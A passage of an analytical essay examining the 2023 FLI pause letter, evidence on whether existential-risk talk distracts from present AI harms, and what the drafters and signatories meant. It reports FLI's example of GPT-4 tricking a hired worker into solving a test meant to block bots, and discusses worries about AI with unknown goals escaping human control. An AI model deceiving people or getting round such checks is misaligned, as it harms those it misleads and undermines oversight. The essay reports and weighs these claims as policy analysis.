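Swoboda and colleagues asked whether each effect had happened, whether talk of existential risk had caused it, and whether it would distract anybody. Funding for generative AI did grow almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they think ChatGPT is the simpler explanation, since its release made people want to invest and also made them worry. They give a similar answer about executives, who have dominated policy debates in many industries, including tobacco and energy, where they usually played down the risks of their products.

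Their answers on the other two effects are less convincing. They answer the claim that companies steer discussion towards the future by noting that Google's chief executive called the biased output of its image generator "unacceptable". But a company in the middle of a public embarrassment has little choice about what to discuss. They answer the claim about politicians by pointing out that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk. But the state legislature had to pass that bill before Newsom could veto it, and the critics were complaining about lawmakers spending time on such bills.

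They have a stronger reply to the second premise, which assumes that attention to one risk must take attention away from another. Their main evidence comes from Grunewald (2023), *Attention on existential risk from AI*, which found that public interest in AI ethics held steady or grew as worry about existential risk increased, and that organisations working on AI ethics kept their funding. Interest might still have grown faster without that worry. If Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen are right that present harms can make existential risks worse, reducing those harms can also help reduce existential risk.

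Swoboda and colleagues concede that there could be "some" distraction. For example, cleaning bias and toxic text out of training data may seem urgent to someone worried about present harms but useless to someone worried about an AI takeover. The disagreement is then about the size of the effect, which one can try to measure.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 people. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. Participants read five news headlines, with short lead texts, about either AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits, except for a control group, which read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the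 *New York Times* so that they differed in content but not in tone.

Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. As intended, the headlines about existential risk raised people's rating of AI's capability to cause existential harm, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. If the headlines also distracted people from immediate harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen. The table gives the change in those ratings, with *p*-values that Hoes and Gilardi adjusted for the number of hypotheses they tested.

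| Rating of immediate harms | First measurement | Third study |
|---|---|---|
| Capability (1 to 5) | +0.18, *p* < 0.01 (first study) | +0.12, *p* = 0.22 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | +0.36, *p* = 0.37 (second study) | +0.07, *p* = 0.71 |
| Impact (1 to 10) | −0.42, *p* = 0.051 (second study) | +0.11, *p* = 0.67 |

Only one of the six changes is a decrease. In the second study, people who had read about existential risk thought the impact of immediate harms would be smaller, but the result fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The decrease did not recur in the larger third study. In that study, people in every group thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

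This is fairly good evidence against the simplest version of the argument, in which a person who reads about the end of the world stops caring about biased software. But participants read five headlines once, whereas the critics had in mind months of coverage. Hoes and Gilardi also asked about immediate harms directly, so they could not find out whether people would have thought of those harms unprompted.

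A survey of the public also cannot show what happens inside governments, companies and foundations. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of treating AI as human, notes that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals but leave open what happens to political agendas, funding and regulation. Much of the critics' case was about institutions. Kapoor and Narayanan, for instance, predicted that exaggerated fear would lead companies to lock down their models, making it harder for outside researchers to find security flaws. Neither the philosophical analysis nor the experiments tested that prediction.

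## What the drafters and signatories said they meant

Critics inferred what the pause letter meant mostly from its wording and FLI's reputation. FLI, its advisers and some signatories also explained themselves in 2023, and their explanations don't all agree. The letter's meaning is hard to settle partly because "what the letter meant" could refer to the text's wording, its drafters' intentions or its signatories' beliefs.

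The organiser of any petition can have different reasons for supporting it than the people who sign it, and the text may not state either. Suppose a residents' group asks the council for a lower speed limit outside a school. The organiser may care mostly about air pollution, while most signatories are thinking of their children, and the text mentions only speed. It still isn't a petition about pollution, and we can't infer from the signatures that the organiser cares about road safety.

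### FLI's reply to its critics

The Future of Life Institute published its FAQs on 31 March 2023, the same day as the joint reply by Bender and her co-authors. Asked whether it was unconcerned about present harms, the institute answered "Absolutely not" and named discrimination and bias, misinformation, concentrated economic power, effects on labour, weaponization and environmental damage. It called present harms and the dangers of more powerful AI "not mutually exclusive challenges", and pointed to its support for the EU's AI Act and for arms control on autonomous weapons.

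This is decent evidence that FLI cared about more than existential risk. The policy work is the strongest part, because FLI could not have invented it in two days to placate critics. It is all weaker evidence of what the letter meant, because half of the harms on FLI's list (bias, weapons and the environment) appear nowhere in the letter's body.

FLI also argued that even readers who thought AGI was hype had reason to support a pause, because existing systems could already do harm. It gave three examples. Researchers had shown that a model for designing medicines could design biochemical weapons, GPT-4 had tricked a hired worker into solving a test meant to keep bots out, and a person had died by suicide after conversations with a chatbot. Neither the FAQs nor the letter uses the words "existential" or "extinction".

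FLI wrote that not all signatories "agree with us a hundred percent – that's OK", and added a disclaimer that the FAQs did not necessarily reflect the signatories' views.

### Tegmark, Russell and Bengio on losing control

Max Tegmark, FLI's president, was the most explicit about extinction. In an article for TIME, he compared the world's response to AI to the film *Don't Look Up*, in which most people ignore an approaching comet. Futurism quoted him as calling unaligned superintelligence "another existential threat" and citing a survey in which half of AI researchers gave AI at least a ten percent chance of causing human extinction. Six months after the letter, he told The Guardian (2023) that people should not describe "god-like" AI as a long-term threat, because some practitioners expected it within a few years. Kapoor and Narayanan had listed the letter's last question under "Long-term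 existential risks", and Tegmark would presumably have disputed only the "long-term" part of that label.

When Tegmark explained why no laboratory had paused, however, he described a loss of control to nobody in particular. He said many executives had privately wanted a pause but were "trapped in this race to the bottom against each other". *Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023), a study of the letter's signatories by two MIT students, reports that he had said much the same on a podcast in April 2023. On the podcast he blamed Moloch, the monster in Allen Ginsberg's poem "Howl", whose name has become shorthand for competitive pressures that push everyone towards a result nobody chose. The two worries fit together, since a race gives companies a reason to build systems before anyone knows how to control them.

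Stuart Russell, whom FLI had consulted on the draft, wrote about controlling the AI systems themselves. In a Guardian article of 2 April 2023, which Struckman and Kupiec quote, he granted that GPT-4 had a limited ability to form and carry out complex plans, but thought it hard to say that later releases would be as limited. He had asked Sébastien Bubeck, who had studied GPT-4, whether the model had developed its own goals and was pursuing them. Bubeck replied, "We have no idea." Russell's worry fits the reading of the last question in which AI systems take control, though a program with unknown goals is still far from one that runs a civilization.

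Yoshua Bengio, the other named adviser, said at a press conference with FLI that he was worried about harmful uses of powerful AI tools, for which he thought society was unprepared (Mila, *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*, 2023). He wanted international discussions like those on nuclear weapons, and he thought six months would not be enough. In *Slowing down development of AI systems passing the Turing test*, he wrote that he signed to alert the public to an acceleration that was coming at the expense of precaution and ethics. He added that he probably would not have signed such a letter a year earlier, because he had not expected the acceleration. In May he called the competition between companies "unhealthy" and a "vicious circle" (Fortune, 2023).

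Bengio doesn't mention extinction in any of these remarks. But he signed the extinction statement at the end of May, so either he was already worried about extinction in March and didn't stress it, or he became worried during the spring.

### Aguirre's comment on the forum

On 14 October 2023, the user "aaguirre" wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that FLI's call for a pause was "not, in my view, on the basis of any particular capability or risk". He gave the reason as the out-of-control race to run ever larger experiments without reasonable assurances of safety. Quoted alone, the first statement is the closest anyone at FLI came to rejecting the existential-risk reading.

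The user aaguirre is Anthony Aguirre. The account's profile describes a physics professor at UC Santa Cruz who co-founded FLI and the forecasting site Metaculus, which matches FLI's biography of Aguirre. The account's replies also include an e-mail address for "anthony" at FLI's domain.

In context, the comment looks less like a rejection. Aguirre was replying to *RSPs are pauses done right* (evhub, 2023), a post in which an Anthropic researcher argued for responsible scaling policies. Under such a policy, a company promises to stop enlarging its models when tests find certain dangerous capabilities, and to resume once it has the right safeguards. Aguirre replied that a company deciding when to resume would face the same competitive pressure as before. He wanted companies to show outside bodies that scaling was safe before they went ahead. When he denied that the pause rested on a particular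 capability or risk, he mainly meant that it didn't have to wait for tests to find a dangerous capability. In the same comment, he wrote that nobody should lift the pause without a demonstration "that the risk is lifted", which suggests he did have a risk in mind.

A month later, Aguirre (2023) stated his fears more clearly in *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future*. He warned that humanity might "irreversibly cross a threshold" by building AI that is better than people at cognitive tasks in general, and that such AI would probably be "uncontrollable in several senses". The forum comment is therefore good evidence that the race explains why FLI asked for a pause when it did, but weak evidence that existential risk was not among FLI's reasons.

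### What the early signatories told two students

Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec wanted to know why people had signed the letter. In April and May 2023, they wrote to the first hundred signatories with public e-mail addresses and to nearly every early signatory connected with MIT. They sent 143 e-mails and received 37 contributions. They spoke with 21 of the contributors and offered the others online forms. The participants read and approved what the students wrote about them.

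Almost none of these signatories had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed. They wanted to give cautious companies a justification for slowing down, to push regulators to act, or to get the public's attention. Several disagreed with much of the text. Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong, and one anonymous signatory had not read the whole letter.

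Struckman and Kupiec report that a large majority did not, in the words of another anonymous signatory, "envision the apocalyptic scenario that some parts of the document warn about". The table lists some of the worries they discussed instead, with James Koppel as the exception.

| Signatory | Field | Worries |
|---|---|---|
| Moshe Vardi | Computer science | Polarization, phishing, jobs lost to automation |
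| Alan Winfield | Robot ethics | Careless engineering, treatment of content moderators |
| Peter Reiner | Neuroethics | Companies more powerful than most states |
| Benjamin Rosman | Robotics | Misinformation, mass unemployment, misuse |
| Andrew Barto | Reinforcement learning | Political manipulation, releasing untested systems |
| James Koppel | Software quality | AI eradicating humankind |

Job losses came up in most of the interviews. On engineering, Winfield asked people to imagine "move fast and break things" as the motto of a railway, and Barto said that a civil engineer with a new kind of bridge would not just build it and let the public try it out.

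Some of these worries are about losing control of a civilization, though not to machines. Reiner said a few companies were close to being more powerful than the largest nation states, and that "we're just walking blindly into that situation". Vardi thought AI already ran the world in many ways, by choosing what people see in order to maximize profit. Either could have answered the letter's last question with a firm no while giving little thought to extinction.

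Two signatories, Vardi and Koppel, held very different views. Vardi "disagreed with almost every line" of the letter. "Doomsday is not upon us," he said, and he wanted to deal with the "clear and present danger" first. He signed because it was the first public statement in which many technology leaders said that AI was too important to leave to the free market. Koppel worried most about existential risk and thought that no system more powerful than GPT-4 was safe to develop. He argued that we should not pursue powerful AI if it had even a 1% chance of eradicating humankind. In the inequality given earlier, he took *L* to be so large that a *p* of 0.01 was enough. Koppel thought he and someone like Vardi could sign the same letter because FLI wanted to "get as many people on board as possible with some common ground".

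The students admit most of the study's limits. They call the sample "exceptionally small" and its bias "unabashed". About a quarter of their e-mails led to a contribution, and MIT is over-represented. The early signatories were largely experts whom FLI had approached personally, so their views may differ from those of the tens of thousands who signed later. "A large majority" is also an impression rather than a count. The forms had no item that named existential risk or covered any of the letter's four questions. The closest item was whether unintentionally misaligned AI was a greater concern than AI that people misuse on purpose.

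Even a perfect sample of signatories would have shown why people signed the letter, not what its text meant. The study may slightly support the existential-risk reading of the text, because the anonymous signatory who did not expect an apocalypse still thought that parts of the letter warned of one. Struckman and Kupiec also read the letter that way, since they wrote that only "a few aligned with the letter's existential focus". They agreed with the critics about what worried FLI, and disagreed mainly with the assumption that the signatories shared that worry.

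### People who wanted a stronger letter

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), has long argued that advanced AI is likely to kill everyone. He refused to sign the letter and wrote in an essay for TIME that it understated the seriousness of the situation and asked for too little. He expected people to build an AI that "does not do what we want, and does not care for us", as FA Magazine quoted him, and he thought the likely result was "a total loss". He wanted a complete worldwide halt that would not end after six months.

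Yudkowsky complained that the letter understated the danger, which suggests that it was not as plain a warning of extinction as some critics thought. But a letter can only understate a danger it discusses, and he was also glad that people were signing, which suggests that he saw it as a mild version of his own warning.

The writer Zvi Mowshowitz collected dozens of reactions within days of the letter's publication. He supported the letter and shared Yudkowsky's fear of extinction, but in *On the FLI AI-Risk Open Letter* he complained that the drafters had conflated two worries. He wrote that propaganda and lost jobs were fundamentally different from machines displacing humanity and people losing control of the future, and that they called for very different responses. He therefore read the last two questions much as Kapoor and Narayanan did, although he thought the letter should say more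 about existential risk and they thought it should say less.

Mowshowitz was "very confident", though he offered no inside knowledge, that the drafters had mixed the two kinds of harm on purpose, because a pause in training was the one available step that would help with both. His explanation is close to Koppel's remark about common ground. FLI's claim that it cared about both kinds of harm explains the mixture equally well, and the two explanations could both be true. If the present harms were a "peace offering" to people who cared about them, as Mowshowitz put it, the offer failed. He named Bender and Narayanan among those who had rejected it.

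Mowshowitz's best point about the wording concerned the letter's demand for confidence that a new system's effects will be positive and its risks manageable. He would have asked instead for certainty that the system could be contained and "does not pose an existential risk to humanity". The drafters could easily have written that, but they chose a standard that a system could fail just by putting too many people out of work. This suggests that they wanted the text to cover more than existential risk, even if that risk worried some of them most.

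Mowshowitz's survey also shows how varied the support was. Jaan Tallinn, another FLI founder, explained the letter on the BBC, and Mowshowitz thought existential risk was clearly Tallinn's reason for supporting it. In his own endorsement, Tegmark played down the question about jobs. Nate Soares of MIRI signed even though he preferred Yudkowsky's position.

In *If AI scaling is to be shut down*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson complained that he could not tell what the letter's reason for a pause was. He noted that many of the signatories probably agreed about little else, and asked whether the same rationale would have stopped the printing press. He also addressed those who had recently mocked GPT as unimpressive, asking them, if the problem was that GPT-4 was too smart, "why can't you bring yourself to say so?" Aaronson had read plenty about existential risk from AI, so his difficulty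 is some evidence that the letter does not state its reason clearly.

### The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute released another open letter, the *Statement on Superintelligence*. It asks for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The ban would last until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that development "will be done safely and controllably". More than 71,000 people have signed.

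Extinction and loss of control appear only in an introductory paragraph headed "Context", not in the statement itself. That paragraph lists concerns that superintelligence has raised. People might lose their economic value and their power, along with their freedom, civil liberties, dignity and control. The list also covers threats to national security and ends with "even potential human extinction". The press focused on extinction, with headlines such as The Daily Beast's *'Godfathers of AI' Warn Superintelligence Could Trigger Human Extinction*.

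FLI's October 2025 statement on superintelligence is weaker evidence of what FLI meant in 2023 than the Asilomar principles of 2017 or Tegmark's TIME article, which appeared the same year as the letter. The people behind the 2025 statement and the letter are much the same, and the statement's concerns overlap with the letter's questions about jobs, about minds that might "obsolete" us, and about control. But by October 2025 hundreds of experts had signed the extinction statement, so even a group that had never thought about extinction before 2023 might well have mentioned it. The subject had also changed, from the successors of GPT-4 to AI that outperforms everyone.

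Tegmark told The Guardian that before the pause letter people had been afraid to voice their anxiety about AI "for fear of coming across as scare-mongering luddites", and that the letter had made doing so socially acceptable. He was talking about other people, but if the drafters had felt some of the same fear, it might explain the change in vocabulary. They would have had a motive to leave "extinction" out in March 2023 but not in 2025.

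The 2025 list may be more useful as evidence of what FLI meant by "control". FLI put the loss of control next to the loss of freedom and dignity, and named extinction separately, as something worse. If its staff used the word the same way in 2023, "loss of control of our civilization" was not a euphemism for human extinction. This inference also uses a 2025 text to interpret one written two and a half years earlier, so it deserves the same caution.
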